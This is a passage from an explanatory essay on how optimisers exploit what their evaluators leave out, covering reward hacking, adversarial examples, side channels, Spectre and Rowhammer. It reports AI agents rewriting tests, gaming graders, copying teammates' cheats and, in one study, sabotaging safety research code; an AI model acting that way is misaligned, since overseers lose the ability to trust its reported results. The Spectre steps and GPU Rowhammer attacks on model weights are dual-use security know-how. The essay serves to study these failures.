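and gives many different behaviours the same score. A valid proof and an invented one, for instance, may both get full marks. These behaviours form an equivalence class, and the score is the summary. Training then searches hard for high scores, and over repeated rounds the model and its evaluator adapt to each other, which can entrench their shared blind spots.

Wang and colleagues sort hacks into four levels. At the feature level, a model exaggerates a surface trait that tends to accompany good ratings. For example, people often rate longer answers more highly, so models learn to pad their answers. *AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026), a collection of researchers' anecdotes, describes an extreme case. OpenAI researchers trained a language model too hard to produce text with positive sentiment, and it turned every story they tried into a wedding party. In at least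 one case, it ended its story and began an unrelated one about a wedding.

At the representation level, the model skips the work that the score is supposed to reflect. If a checker grades only the final answer to a mathematics problem, a lucky guess with an invented derivation gets the same score as a real solution.

At the evaluator level, the model exploits weaknesses in the judge. Dharna and colleagues describe a system in which one language model wrote programming puzzles and another labelled the skills each puzzle required, with the aim of filling an archive with every combination of skills. In one experiment, the first model began to claim, in comments above simple scripts, that the scripts required skills such as tree traversal. The labeller copied the claims, so the archive seemed full of varied and difficult puzzles.

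The environment level covers the files, logs and sensors used in evaluation. For example, a coding agent may rewrite a test so that it always passes.

If the hypothesis is right that the fault lies in squeezing preferences into a score, changing the training method should not cure it. Consistent with this prediction, Wang and colleagues cite evidence that models trained directly on people's choices, without a separate reward model, also drift towards long answers and get worse after too much optimisation. An evaluator that sees more is not always harder to fool. In the puzzle archive, the researchers solved the problem by removing the comments and showing the labeller only the code.

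Much of the rest is redescription. Every practical evaluator discards something, so after any hack we can point to what C left out, but the formula alone doesn't predict which omission a model will exploit. It also doesn't explain why a model would prefer the invented proof, since both proofs score the same; the invented one must also be easier to produce. Length doesn't fit the equation well either, because an evaluator that gives padded answers higher scores has taken length into account and misjudged it. And a model that rewrites the test has replaced C with another function. Equivalence classes explain the representation level best.

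Wang and colleagues also expect models to move from the feature level to the environment level as they become more capable. But some very simple optimisers have operated at the environment level without any understanding of their evaluators. In 2002 an evolutionary search meant to build an oscillator instead built a radio, which picked up signals from computers in the laboratory. A year earlier, Wilke and colleagues had tried to stop self-copying programs from evolving faster replication. They tested each mutant in isolation and discarded any that copied itself faster than its parent. Replication rates rose anyway, because the programs had evolved to recognise the inputs of the test environment and to stop copying themselves there.

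### Cases from games and laboratories

In the best-known case in *AI Finds A Way*, researchers trained an agent on the boat-racing video game CoastRunners. They used the game's score as the reward and assumed that a high score would mean finishing the race. Instead, the agent circled indefinitely in a lagoon, knocking over three targets each time they reappeared. Although it caught fire, hit other boats and went the wrong way, it scored on average 20 per cent more than human players.

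The score itself was a poor choice in that case, but in the dungeon game NetHack the fault was in the check for success. Researchers trained an agent to find the Oracle, a character who lives several levels down, and it reached an unprecedented success rate of 40 per cent. They then found that the agent stayed on the first level, where it killed and ate a yellow mould that causes hallucinations. Every monster on the screen then changed its appearance at each step, until one beside the agent looked like the Oracle and the check recorded a success.

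Earlier agents had not found this trick. The researchers suspected that theirs did because a language model's judgments of what counts as progress in the game helped it explore better. In Minecraft, narrower prior knowledge had the opposite effect. An agent trained on human play learned to click a recipe and close the inventory at the right moment, which made an item appear without being crafted, and the reward function counted it. A version pretrained only on the first few minutes of human games, when players reliably build basic tools, did not learn to do this.

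Having a person judge the result does not remove the problem. In another experiment, people watched videos of a robot hand and chose the clips in which it seemed closest to grasping an object. The agent learned to put the hand between the camera and the object, so that the hand only appeared to grasp it. The researchers added visual cues that made depth easier to judge.

In a physical laboratory, an optimiser has more variables to use and more things to damage. The circuit that became a radio used the tracks of its circuit board as an aerial. Its score rewarded any output that looked steady over two milliseconds, and the fluctuations in frequency were visible only on an oscilloscope. A learned controller for the plasma in a fusion reactor tried strategies that a cautious engineer would avoid because they could damage the machine. This is neglect, as in the factory example, where the managers'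 score left out maintenance.

Dharna and colleagues selected these stories because they were surprising, so the collection can show how hacks work but not how common they are.

### How often models hack, and what follows

Rates of reward hacking depend heavily on the task. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, reported in 2025 that OpenAI's o3 hacked its score in 39 of 128 runs on research-engineering tasks, about 30 per cent, but in only 8 of 1,087 runs on a broader set of software tasks. On the research-engineering tasks, the model could usually read the code that computed its score.

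Some hacks exploit chance. *Reward Hacking*, a digest of a 2026 Anthropic report on one of its models, describes a model that kept running the same code to try to get a fast timing by luck. The model's notes included "Try 8 more runs to get a lucky low". The model was deliberately selecting on noise, which the previous section treated as an accident of choosing high scorers.

In *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL*, published late in 2025, MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic tested whether a model that learns to hack changes in other ways. They gave a model documents describing ways to cheat on coding tasks, then trained it on coding environments from Anthropic's production training that they knew were vulnerable. As the model learned to cheat, it also began to misbehave in tests unrelated to scoring. When given the code of a safety research project to work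 on, it tried to sabotage the code in 12 per cent of runs. Conventional safety training on chat-style questions made the model behave well in chat, but not when it acted as an agent.

One remedy was to tell the model during training that cheating was acceptable in that setting. It still cheated, but most of the wider misbehaviour disappeared. That misbehaviour therefore came less from the cheating itself than from the model learning that it was the kind of system that breaks rules. The experiment shows that hacking can lead to wider misbehaviour, but not how often this happens in ordinary training, because the researchers chose vulnerable environments and supplied the methods for cheating.

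OpenAI describes a related possibility, which it calls reward-seeking, in which a model represents its grader and acts on what it predicts the grader will reward. OpenAI compares this to an image classifier that learned to recognise which hospital had taken an X-ray instead of signs of disease. In training, a model that pursues the task and one that pursues the grader's reward may behave identically and get the same scores. Their behaviour differs only when the grader can be fooled or is absent.

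Not every serious failure can be blamed on reward hacking. After cybersecurity incidents involving its models in 2026, Anthropic could not identify a single root cause. Its pre-release checks had not warned of misbehaviour this severe.

### Cheating that spreads between agents

All these rates describe agents working alone or under a fixed evaluator. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, studied what happens when agents can see one another's work. Vaid ran 17 preregistered experiments with 20,111 agents, counting an agent once for each round it played. Each agent received a programming problem whose visible tests included one wrong expected value, so every correct solution failed. The instructions forbade bypassing the tests and told agents to stop and explain if they could not complete the task. Writing code that returned the wrong value just for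 that test, for instance, counted as cheating.

Most experiments used one OpenAI model, gpt-5.6-luna. When its agents worked alone, 7 per cent cheated. In teams with a shared record of submissions, 33 per cent cheated in the first round, while the record was still empty. Vaid found that the cause was a sentence given only to the teams, which said that a submission would be labelled accepted if it passed the visible tests. When agents working alone were given this sentence, 30 of 68 cheated, compared with 4 of 68 team agents who were not given it.

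Once a teammate's cheat appeared in the record as accepted, 94 per cent of the agents who saw it cheated, compared with 4 per cent of those who saw only honest work. Other models responded in the same direction but to different degrees:

| Model | No accepted cheat in view | One | Three |
|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-5.6-luna | 44% | 96% | 100% |
| gpt-4.1 | 9% | 86% | 94% |
| gpt-5.6-terra | 17% | 58% | 68% |

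Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated, and when it could see a cheat that had been accepted, it reported the faulty test in all 84 cases. This may not hold for other Anthropic models or settings, since Vaid cites another 2026 study in which Claude Opus 4.7 copied hacks from teammates' code far more often than GPT-5.5.

Compression alone does not easily explain these results. The faulty test discarded the same information in every condition, yet the rate of cheating ranged from 0% to 100%, depending on the model and the other text it had been given.

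Seeing an accepted cheat might lead agents to copy it because it suggests that cheating is allowed, or because it shows them how to cheat. The single sentence about acceptance had an effect even though it contained no method, which favours the first explanation. So does an experiment in which copying fell from 96 to 68 per cent when the record added that auditors had later withdrawn the acceptance. But 68 per cent is still a large majority, which suggests that a working method matters too. In another experiment, an AI reviewer read each submission and approved only 1 of 172 cheats. Of the 172 agents who then saw the cheat in the record, almost always marked as rejected, 59 still cheated.

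Agents that had seen an accepted cheat were more likely to cheat on new work in the same conversation. Of these agents, 70 per cent cheated on a second problem whose record was empty, against 32 per cent of agents whose first problem also had an empty record. When a fresh agent took over with only the first agent's notes, the rate was 39 per cent, so most of the effect disappeared.

Vaid also built 12 networks of 256 agents, each of which saw unlabelled code from six neighbours. One planted agent cheated in every round. On the first problem, cheating rose from 11 per cent in the round after the planted agent first cheated to 30 per cent three rounds later. Of the agents with a cheating neighbour, 44 per cent cheated, compared with 2 per cent of the others. Warnings from honest agents limited the final rate to 12 per cent. On a second problem, however, all 3,055 agents followed the rule.

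Warnings worked better when they came early. In small teams, 20 per cent of agents cheated after an honest teammate warned them about an unlabelled cheat, but 82 per cent did so when the same warning came after the cheat had been accepted in the record.

Every task was a programming problem that agents could pass only by cheating, and in most experiments Vaid planted the first cheat, so these figures don't estimate how often agents cheat in ordinary work. The comparisons between conditions are much stronger evidence, because they varied the record while keeping the tasks the same.

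### Unread or unreadable

Most of these hacks would have been obvious to anyone who looked. A few seconds of video show that the boat is not racing. An edited test appears in the list of changed files, and the reviewer in Vaid's experiment recognised nearly every cheat by reading the code. The people in charge had all the concepts they needed to recognise the hacks, but they were watching a score that hid the difference between cheating and doing the task, and they did not check the available information that the score left out.

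Because human attention is limited, Anthropic's reviewers used tools that summarise transcripts and then summarise the summaries to examine several hundred thousand training transcripts for the model in *Reward Hacking*. A person reading the final summaries can notice a hack only if every round of summarising keeps it, even when it is plain in the full transcript.

The robot hand is a harder case because people were looking directly at the behaviour they wanted to judge. They knew what grasping was, but they could not tell from a single camera angle whether the hand was holding the object or was just in front of it. The remedy was more information about depth, not a new concept. The researchers in the radio case also had the relevant concept, but they had no reason to apply it to a circuit that was supposed to be an oscillator.

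Hacks on learned evaluators come closest to exploiting something for which people have no concept. Dharna and colleagues describe a project that automatically searched for prompts that would make a language model give unsafe answers, using a second model to score how unsafe each answer was. The search found prompts so unusual that the scoring model began to rate safe answers as unsafe, and the project's archive filled with attacks that did not work. A person could see that the answers were harmless, but it was much less obvious what in the wording had misled the scoring model. The researchers did not need to find out, because they replaced the scores with a judge that compared answers, which proved harder to fool.

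## Adversarial examples

Image classifiers can fail in the same way as the scoring model that rated harmless answers as unsafe. Researchers understand the failure better in images because they can calculate how a network's output depends on every pixel. An attacker takes a photograph that a network correctly labels as a dog and alters the pixels slightly until the network labels it as a cat, though people still see a dog. Their description of the picture is the summary, and the alteration is a discarded variable that the network responds to.

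### How tiny changes add up

A colour picture of 224 by 224 pixels consists of 150,528 numbers, which give the red, green and blue at each point. Suppose a classifier multiplies each number by a weight, adds up the results and answers "cat" if the total is above zero:

s = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₙxₙ

An attacker may change each number by at most ε. The best attack raises every number with a positive weight by ε and lowers every number with a negative weight by ε. All the changes then push the score the same way, and it rises by

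ε × (|w₁| + |w₂| + … + |wₙ|)

If each number runs from 0 to 1, the smallest step in an ordinary image file is 1/255, or one grey level. With weights of average size 0.01, changing every number by one grey level raises the score by 150,528 × 0.01 / 255, or about 5.9. Under the usual formula for turning scores into probabilities, that raises the probability of "cat" from 5 per cent to 95 per cent.

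Random changes of the same size do almost nothing, because they mostly cancel out. If every weight has size 0.01 and the attacker tosses a coin to decide whether to raise or lower each number, the score typically moves by about 0.015, nearly 400 times less. A classifier can therefore pass many tests with random noise and still fail against someone who knows its weights, much like Yudkowsky's program with its very rare bad inputs.

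*Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (2014), by Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, proposed this arithmetic as the reason adversarial examples exist. They call the effect "accidental steganography", because a linear classifier responds to whatever matches its weights, even if the picture contains much stronger patterns. According to the textbook *Mathematical theory of deep learning* (2024), reversing a score s requires changing every number by exactly 2|s| divided by the sum of the absolute weights. Each extra input adds to that sum and shrinks the change needed, so pictures with many pixels can be easy to attack.

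Deep networks are not linear, but many are made of a very large number of linear pieces. If the linear explanation were complete, a picture and its adversarial version should usually fall on the same piece. *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) reports that they fall on different ones, and that a network is less linear along the attacker's direction than along a random one. This counts against the explanation, but an attacker can still add up small changes. In projected gradient descent (PGD), a standard attack, the attacker calculates the best small step from the current picture, takes it, and recalculates, staying within the limit ε. Each step only requires the network to be roughly linear near the current picture.

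### Robust and non-robust features

Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, argued that the patterns people ignore help to predict the right label, so training gives them weight.

In their definitions, a feature f turns a picture x into a number, scaled to have a mean of zero and a variance of one. With two classes, the label y is +1 or −1. A feature is useful if it agrees with the label on average:

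E[y · f(x)] > 0

It is robust if it still does so after an attacker has made the worst permitted change δ to each picture:

E[min over δ of y · f(x + δ)] > 0

A useful feature that fails the second test is non-robust. As an invented example, suppose the shape of the ears scores 0.3 on the first test and an attacker can lower that score by 0.1, to 0.2. A faint texture scores 0.6, but an attacker can lower that by 2, to −1.4. Ordinary training evaluates a network only on unaltered pictures, so it favours the texture.

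Ilyas and colleagues tested the idea on CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs in ten categories. They first tried to remove the non-robust features from the training pictures, using a network that had undergone adversarial training, which is training on attacked pictures with their correct labels. For each original picture, they took a different, randomly chosen one and adjusted its pixels until the network's last internal layer responded almost as it did to the original. They gave the result the original's label. They then trained a new network on these rebuilt pictures without adversarial training. As a control, they repeated the procedure but rebuilt the pictures with an ordinary network.

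| How the network was trained | Accuracy on unaltered pictures | Accuracy under attack |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 95.3% | 0% |
| Adversarial training | 90.8% | 70.9% |
| Ordinary training on pictures rebuilt with the adversarially trained network | 85.4% | 21.9% |
| Ordinary training on pictures rebuilt with the ordinary network | 87.7% | 0% |

The third network was trained without adversarial images, yet it resisted some attacks, so part of the vulnerability must come from the training data.

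In the second experiment, Ilyas and colleagues did the reverse. They altered each picture slightly so that an ordinary network mistook it for another class, then labelled it as that class. To a person, the new training pictures looked mislabelled, with obvious dogs labelled "cat", for example. They trained a fresh network on these pictures and tested it on unaltered ones with correct labels. When they chose the false classes at random, the network got 63.3 per cent right, compared with 10 per cent for guessing. On a set of larger photographs of nine kinds of animal, the figure was 87.9 per cent.

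A little information from the visible shapes might have leaked into the random version. In a stricter test, all the images in a class were given the label of one particular other class, so a network that learned from the visible shapes would be systematically wrong. Accuracy was still 43.7 per cent on CIFAR-10 and 64.4 per cent on the animals. The alterations must therefore have carried information about the classes they imitated, much as training text can carry hidden signals between language models.

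This also helps explain why an adversarial example made for one network often fools another. Networks trained on similar data learn similar non-robust features. Ilyas and colleagues trained five network architectures on the mislabelled pictures, and the original attacks most often fooled the architectures that learned most from them.

### Features or bugs

Li, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features*, objected that a pattern may help a network predict labels without being useful in any wider sense. They built training sets containing mainly robust or mainly non-robust features, and used each for ordinary training with labels and for three kinds of learning without labels: matching altered copies of the same picture, filling in missing patches and removing noise. They then trained a simple classifier on what each network had learned, and expressed its accuracy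 as a fraction of what the same method achieved with the original pictures.

On CIFAR-10, the lowest of the four fractions was 0.79 for robust features and 0.31 for non-robust ones. On a harder set with 200 categories, the figures were 0.67 and 0.13. Adversarial examples transferred well between networks of different designs trained with labels, but poorly between networks trained by different kinds of learning, even when they shared a design. Li and colleagues conclude that non-robust features are shortcuts specific to one kind of learning.

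The results of Li and colleagues are compatible with the mislabelling experiment, because Ilyas and colleagues defined usefulness as agreement with the label and Li and colleagues require more than that. An attacker needs only a pattern the target network responds to, so the objection matters more for the claim that these patterns belong to the pictures themselves. A pattern that only one kind of learning can use also depends on the learner.

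Some adversarial examples don't use predictive patterns. Crawford, Khanna and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal*, call these "adversarial bugs" and propose a way to identify them. They train four more copies of the target network from different random starting points. If an alteration that fools the target also changes the copies' average answer, it has probably manipulated a feature that the networks all learned. If that answer hardly changes, the alteration has probably exploited a quirk of the target. Crawford and colleagues scale the change so that 1 equals the difference between the copies' answers for an ordinary dog and an ordinary cat.

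The table gives the share of successful attacks on CIFAR-10 that scored below 0.1, and so were probably bugs:

| Largest change allowed, in grey levels | Ordinary network | Adversarially trained network |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 64% | |
| 3 | 40% | |
| 5 | 15% | 43% |
| 8 | 0.2% | 37% |
| 16 | | 25% |
| 32 | | 4% |

The smallest alterations that fool an ordinary network thus tend to exploit its quirks, and larger ones mostly manipulate shared features. The cut-off at 0.1 is arbitrary, and a real feature that only the target learned would count as a bug. But two further tests support the distinction. Crawford and colleagues designed examples to fool the target but not its copies. After random flips, crops and similar changes, 86 per cent of these went back to their original label, compared with under 5 per cent of ordinary adversarial examples. A network trained on these non-transferring examples,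 with random false labels, scored 11 per cent on normal pictures, about chance. Using ordinary adversarial examples instead raised the score to 62 per cent, close to the original result.

The two weaknesses also respond to different remedies. Sharpness-aware minimisation trains a network so that small changes to its weights do little harm. At three grey levels, it cut the share of bugs from 40 to 16 per cent, but it did not increase the size of the alteration an attacker needed to manipulate features. Adversarial training increased that size about fourfold.

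Crawford and colleagues also re-examined the rebuilt pictures, which were supposed to contain only robust features. A network trained on them in the ordinary way was 2 per cent accurate under attack at eight grey levels, compared with 62 per cent for an adversarially trained one. Most of the successful attacks manipulated features rather than bugs, so the network had apparently still learned fragile features from these pictures. A training set does not determine which features a network uses, because the network can combine the same pixels in many ways.

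### The superposition account

Gorton and Lewis (2025), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*, look for the cause of adversarial examples in how networks store features. A layer with n neurons can represent each feature as a direction in n-dimensional space. At most n directions can all be at right angles, but a network can store many more features by letting them overlap slightly, which is called superposition. This works well on normal pictures because few features are active at once, so the network can treat the small false signals from overlap as zero.

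If feature i has strength aᵢ and its direction overlaps with the target feature's by oᵢ, the false signal in the target is

a₁o₁ + a₂o₂ + … + aₘoₘ

If 100 features each overlap the target by 0.1, an attacker who raises each of them by 0.05 adds 0.5 to the target. Small changes add up as they do in the linear classifier, with features in place of pixels, and the errors can build up from layer to layer. This overlap would also explain why the alterations look like noise, since the features involved may have nothing else in common.

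Gorton and Lewis trained small networks to compress 100 features into 20 neurons and reconstruct them. Rarer features led the networks to use more superposition, which generally made them easier to attack. Adversarial training reduced superposition. In ResNet18, a real image network, they could measure superposition only indirectly, by how well a second network could break its activity down into separate features. The second network did this better for adversarially trained versions of ResNet18. PGD attacks also raised the number of active features at the last stage from about 126 to 351, but a simpler one-step attack raised it only to 128, so an attack doesn't have to activate many extra features there.

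The researchers had no way to change superposition directly in ResNet18, so their experiment cannot show how much of the network's vulnerability superposition causes. The superposition explanation may also be compatible with that of Ilyas and colleagues, which concerns what the features predict, not how a network stores them.

In *Why Does Robustness Reduce Superposition?*, Elimadi (2026) tries to connect the two accounts using the same kind of small network, with 30 strong features and 70 faint ones that stand in for non-robust features. At all four levels of rarity tested, adversarial training led the network to drop exactly the 70 faint features, while an ordinary network kept all 100 at two of those levels. Adversarial training may therefore reduce superposition by leaving fewer features to store.

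The result is very clean, but the set-up makes it more likely. The strong features are 30 times as large as the faint ones, so the same proportional error in a faint feature adds only 1/900 as much to the squared error that the network minimises. The network can therefore drop a faint feature with almost no increase in error. Many non-robust features in photographs are very useful for classification, so dropping them makes classification noticeably worse.

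### Adversarial training and its cost

Ordinary training adjusts a network to reduce its average error on the training pictures. Adversarial training reduces the average of the worst error that an attacker can cause:

minimise E[max over δ of L(x + δ, y)]

where L is the error and δ is any permitted alteration. In practice the computer attacks each batch of pictures with a method such as PGD, trains the network on the results and repeats. A feature that the attacker can reverse now does more harm than good, so the network learns to rely on it less.

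Adversarial training usually lowers accuracy on normal pictures. On CIFAR-10, accuracy fell by about 4 percentage points for Ilyas and colleagues and by 6 for Crawford and colleagues. But under attack at eight grey levels, Crawford and colleagues' adversarially trained network kept 62 per cent accuracy, compared with less than 1 per cent for the ordinary one. The adversarially trained network's accuracy fell to 14 per cent at 16 grey levels and to 1 per cent at 32. Adversarial training also offers no guarantee against attacks that nobody has tried, unlike randomised smoothing, which averages a network's answers over many noisy copies of a picture.

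Researchers have often overestimated robustness by testing it with weak attacks. Many now use AutoAttack, which *Reducing information dependency does not cause training data privacy* (2026) describes as a fixed set of four attacks with automatic checks that they have run long enough. *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization* (2026) gives AutoAttack results for robust classifiers on ImageNet, a collection of pictures in 1,000 categories, with changes to each pixel limited to four grey levels. A 2022 version of the Swin-B network correctly classified 75.3 per cent of unaltered pictures and 38.8 per cent of attacked ones. A 2024 version with the same number of parameters scored 79.1 and 53.1 per cent. The later version, which is not the most robust classifier in the comparison, still lost about a third of its accuracy to alterations that hardly affect people.

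The later Swin-B improved on both accuracy and robustness, so the two do not trade off at a fixed rate. Ilyas and colleagues describe data for which a classifier could be perfectly accurate and perfectly robust, but ordinary training would produce one that was accurate and not robust. The trade-off arises when robust features alone are not enough for the task, or when training fails to find robust features that would be enough.

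### What people notice

So far we have assumed that people discard the alterations completely. Veerabadran, Goldman and colleagues (2023) tested this in *Subtle adversarial image manipulations influence both human and machine perception*. In their first experiment, 38 people saw each picture very briefly and chose between two categories, such as cat and dog. The researchers had altered each picture by up to 32 grey levels to make a group of networks favour the wrong category. People chose that category about 4 to 9 percentage points more often than when the researchers added the same alteration upside down. However, an alteration this large can hide parts of the picture, and people normally look at pictures for longer.

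The later experiments used changes of 2 to 16 grey levels and set no time limit on viewing. In one, 389 people saw two versions of the same picture side by side. The researchers had altered one version to make networks favour, say, "cat", and the other to make them favour "truck". In some blocks of trials people chose the version that looked more like a cat, and in others the one that looked more like a truck, even if the picture showed something else, such as an omelette. Because the pair stayed the same while the question changed, people could not score above chance just by choosing the more distorted version.

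Across all sizes of alteration, people were biased towards the networks' answer by about 5 to 7 percentage points. With alterations of two grey levels, they agreed with the networks on 52 per cent of trials, where chance was 50 per cent. A network that had played no part in designing the alterations agreed on 85.3 per cent. The effect on people is tiny and takes hundreds of participants to measure, but it is statistically reliable. When people had to name the object, they made few mistakes even at 16 grey levels.

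Whether people discard the alteration therefore depends on which of their responses we treat as the summary. The alteration almost never changes the name they give the object, but it slightly shifts their choice between two nearly identical omelettes, so their visual systems must retain some trace of it.

In *Robustified ANNs Reveal Wormholes Between Human Category Percepts*, Gaziv, Lee and DiCarlo (2023) obtained much larger effects with larger alterations. They showed people a picture for a fifth of a second and asked which of nine kinds of animal it contained. Alterations guided by an ordinary network hardly changed people's answers, but when an adversarially trained network guided them, about 90 per cent of answers no longer matched the original animal. In a second experiment, the researchers aimed for a particular wrong animal, and people chose it 60 per cent of the time, compared with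 11 per cent by chance.

These alterations were visible. Their total size corresponds to a typical change of about 20 grey levels in each of the 150,528 numbers, ten times the smallest alteration in the other study. But people can still recognise a picture after random noise of the same total size is added, and two unrelated photographs typically differ by more than four times as much. Most changes of this size leave human recognition intact, but those that a suitable network finds can disrupt it. Alterations had to be about twice as large to disrupt people's recognition as much as that of the adversarially trained networks.

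Gaziv and colleagues' result fits the idea that adversarial training moves a network towards features people use. To fool such a network, an attacker has to change something people can also see, such as the outline of an ear, which makes the attack harder to hide.

### What networks discard

Networks also ignore differences that are obvious to people. In *Model metamers reveal divergent invariances between biological and artificial neural networks*, Feather, Leclerc and colleagues (2023) started from random noise and adjusted it until a network responded almost exactly as it did to a natural picture. They could match the response at any stage, and every later stage then matched too, including the final label. They call the result a model metamer, after the term for physically different colours that look identical to people.

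People describe an adversarial example and the original picture the same way, but the network labels them differently. A metamer is an image that produces nearly the same response in the network as the original, even though people see something quite different. If a network discarded only the information that people discard, people would recognise its metamers as the original object.

Feather and colleagues tested this on ten vision networks. In each experiment, about 20 people chose which of 16 categories each image belonged to. They could recognise metamers matched at early stages, but their accuracy fell towards chance, about 6 per cent, for metamers matched at the last stages. Many of these looked like noise, although the networks still classified them correctly. Vision networks trained without labels gave similar results, as did two speech-recognition networks, whose metamers sounded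 like noise.

Adversarial training made the metamers easier to recognise, but training with random noise of the same size did not. Even so, people recognised late-stage metamers from adversarially trained networks less well than natural pictures. Among 25 such networks, the more robust ones did not have significantly more recognisable metamers. Two modified versions of AlexNet, an older network, were about equally robust, but people recognised the metamers of one much better than those of the other. A network trained to resist adversarial examples can therefore still be insensitive to differences that people notice.

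The metamers that people found hard to recognise were generally hard for other networks too. Much of what a network discards therefore seems specific to that network, so a second network, trained differently, could detect some changes that the first one misses.

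## Side channels and hardware faults

Engineers choose most of what a computer's official description leaves out, whereas nobody chose what an image network ignores. Programmers write for an instruction set, such as Intel's x86, which lists the operations a processor offers and defines what each one does to the registers and memory. It leaves out how long an operation takes, what stays behind in the processor's internal stores, how much power the chip draws and how much charge each memory cell holds. Leaving these details out is useful because a manufacturer can redesign a chip to run faster and old programs will still give the right answers.

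Reineke (2026), in *Foundations of Hardware-Software Leakage Contracts*, models the instruction set and the processor as two machines. The instruction set's machine has states made up only of registers and memory, and it moves one instruction at a time. The processor moves one clock cycle at a time, and each of its states has two parts:

x = (a, m)

Here a is the content of the registers and memory, and m is the state of everything else in the model, such as caches and predictors. The summary is f(x) = a. The processor is correct if a changes only when an instruction finishes, and then changes as the instruction set prescribes. This definition doesn't constrain m or the number of cycles an instruction takes.

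### Timing and cache leaks

Reineke's example is a small processor that needs 32 cycles for a division, but only one cycle if the divisor is 0 or 1. Suppose a program divides a public number by a secret one. The answer is always correct, but anyone who can see when the division finishes learns whether the secret is one of those two values. If a program divided by 2 for every 1 bit in a secret key and by 1 for every 0 bit, the timing of 128 divisions would reveal a 128-bit key.

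Ordinary hardware tests would not detect this, because they compare the final registers and memory with those of a reference model, and a leaking processor can match the reference exactly (Geier, Hajipour and Reineke, 2025, *Coverage-Guided Pre-Silicon Fuzzing of Open-Source Processors based on Leakage Contracts*).

Caches leak in a similar way. A cache is a small, fast memory that keeps copies of recently used data in blocks. Reading data from the cache takes a few cycles, while fetching it from main memory can take hundreds. Reineke describes a program that reads memory at a secret address and then at an address the attacker supplies. If the two addresses lie in the same block, the second read is fast. The attacker can run the program with one address after another until it finishes sooner than usual. If blocks are 32 bytes long, this can reveal all of the secret address except its last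 five bits, which give only the position within the block.

Mosier, Lachnitt and colleagues (2021), in *Relational Models of Microarchitectures for Formal Security Analyses*, trace such leaks to a common cause. A single run of a program, as the instruction set describes it, can correspond to several runs of the hardware, such as one that finds its data in the cache and one that doesn't. Which of these occurs can depend on secret data, and an attacker with a precise enough clock can tell them apart.

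Better hardware can't prevent every side-channel leak. A program that waits one second if a secret bit is 1 and 100 seconds if it is 0 will leak that bit on any reasonable processor.

### Spectre

In the examples so far, the program itself used the secret. Spectre, disclosed in January 2018, can leak data that, according to the instruction set, the program never reads.

Fetching data from main memory is slow, so when a modern processor's next step depends on a value that hasn't arrived, it predicts the outcome from past behaviour and continues without waiting. If the prediction is wrong, the processor restores its registers and memory, but as *Cats vs. Spectre* (2021) explains, it doesn't fully undo the changes to its cache.

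Consider a program that checks whether a position i lies inside a list A. If it does, the program reads the value y at that position and then looks up entry y in a second list, B. An attacker can exploit this in four steps:

1. The attacker runs the program many times with valid positions, so the processor comes to predict that the check will succeed.
2. The attacker supplies a position beyond the end of A, where some secret is stored. While the check is still waiting for data, the processor runs ahead, reads the secret as y and fetches entry y of B.
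3. The check fails and the processor undoes both reads, but the block containing entry y of B stays in the cache.
4. The attacker works out from the timing of later reads which block is in the cache. If each entry of B has its own block, this reveals y.

At the level of the instruction set, the program only rejected an invalid request. In *Spectre Attacks* (2018), the researchers read the entire memory of a test program they had written. They also showed that JavaScript code on a web page could carry out the attack and break through the barrier meant to confine it.

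*This is How You Lose the Transient Execution War* (2023) describes Spectre as combining two techniques. The attacker manipulates the processor by mistraining its predictor, then extracts the secret through a side channel. The predictor and the cache both belong to m, the state that the abstraction discards, and the attacker writes to the first and reads from the second.

### Rowhammer

In a Rowhammer attack, the attacker uses a discarded variable, the exact charge in a memory cell, to change a program's data. A memory chip stores each bit as electric charge in a tiny cell. The instruction set has only 0 and 1, so many amounts of charge count as the same bit. The charge leaks, so the chip refreshes every row of cells many times a second. Repeatedly activating one row, which a program can do just by reading from it, makes the cells in neighbouring rows leak faster. If a cell loses enough charge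 before its next refresh, its bit flips.

The attacker needs no permission to read or write the neighbouring row. Dullien's analysis of weird machines assumed that the attacker could flip one bit, and Rowhammer is a practical way to do so.

Rowhammer has become easier over time. In *GPUHammer*, Lin, Qu and Saileshwar (2025) cite tests in which the number of activations needed to flip a bit fell from 139,000 in an older type of memory to 10,000 in its successor and 4,800 in a low-power version. They also carried out the first successful Rowhammer attack on a separate graphics processor, the kind of chip that runs most AI models. Graphics memory responds slowly, so they hammered it from many parallel threads and reached nearly 500,000 activations between refreshes, five times as many as with a single thread.

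The attack flipped only eight bits in the four memory banks it targeted, but one flip can be enough to ruin a model. Models often store each weight as a 16-bit number, with five bits giving the power of two. Flipping the highest of those five multiplies a small weight by 2¹⁶, so 0.01 becomes about 655. In five image classifiers, a single flip of this kind reduced accuracy by 56 to 80 per cent.

Memory chips defend against Rowhammer by tracking rows that programs activate unusually often and refreshing their neighbours early. This record is itself a summary, because the chip can track only a limited number of rows. Attackers therefore activate many decoy rows to keep the ones used in the attack off the list.

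Lin, Qu and colleagues (2026) improved on this in *GPUThor* by studying when the defence acts. On the chips they tested, it acted at only about one in 72 regular refresh commands, not at every one as earlier attackers had assumed. They also found that the processor merges repeated reads of the same row, and that spreading the reads across groups of threads prevents this. They could then activate the important rows far more often than the decoys. On the graphics processor used in the 2025 experiment, the number of bit flips rose from 16 to about 114,000 per gigabyte. Another graphics processor had about 378,000 per gigabyte, not far from the 550,000 reported for attacks on ordinary computer memory.

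NVIDIA, which makes these processors, had recommended error-correcting memory as the main protection. It stores check bits with the data, probably one set for every 16 bytes. These can correct one flipped bit and detect two, but three flips can look like a single flip elsewhere, and the memory then "corrects" the wrong bit. With error correction off, Lin and colleagues found 387 cases of two flips in the same 16 bytes and two cases of three. With error correction on, double flips crashed the processor about once an hour.

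Detecting an error didn't always stop the attack either. The processor took about 10 milliseconds to shut down after detecting a double error, and the attacker's program could use the corrupted data until then. Lin and colleagues showed that an attacker could gain higher privileges on the computer even with error correction on. They reported the attack to NVIDIA in April 2026, and NVIDIA planned to publish a security notice that August.

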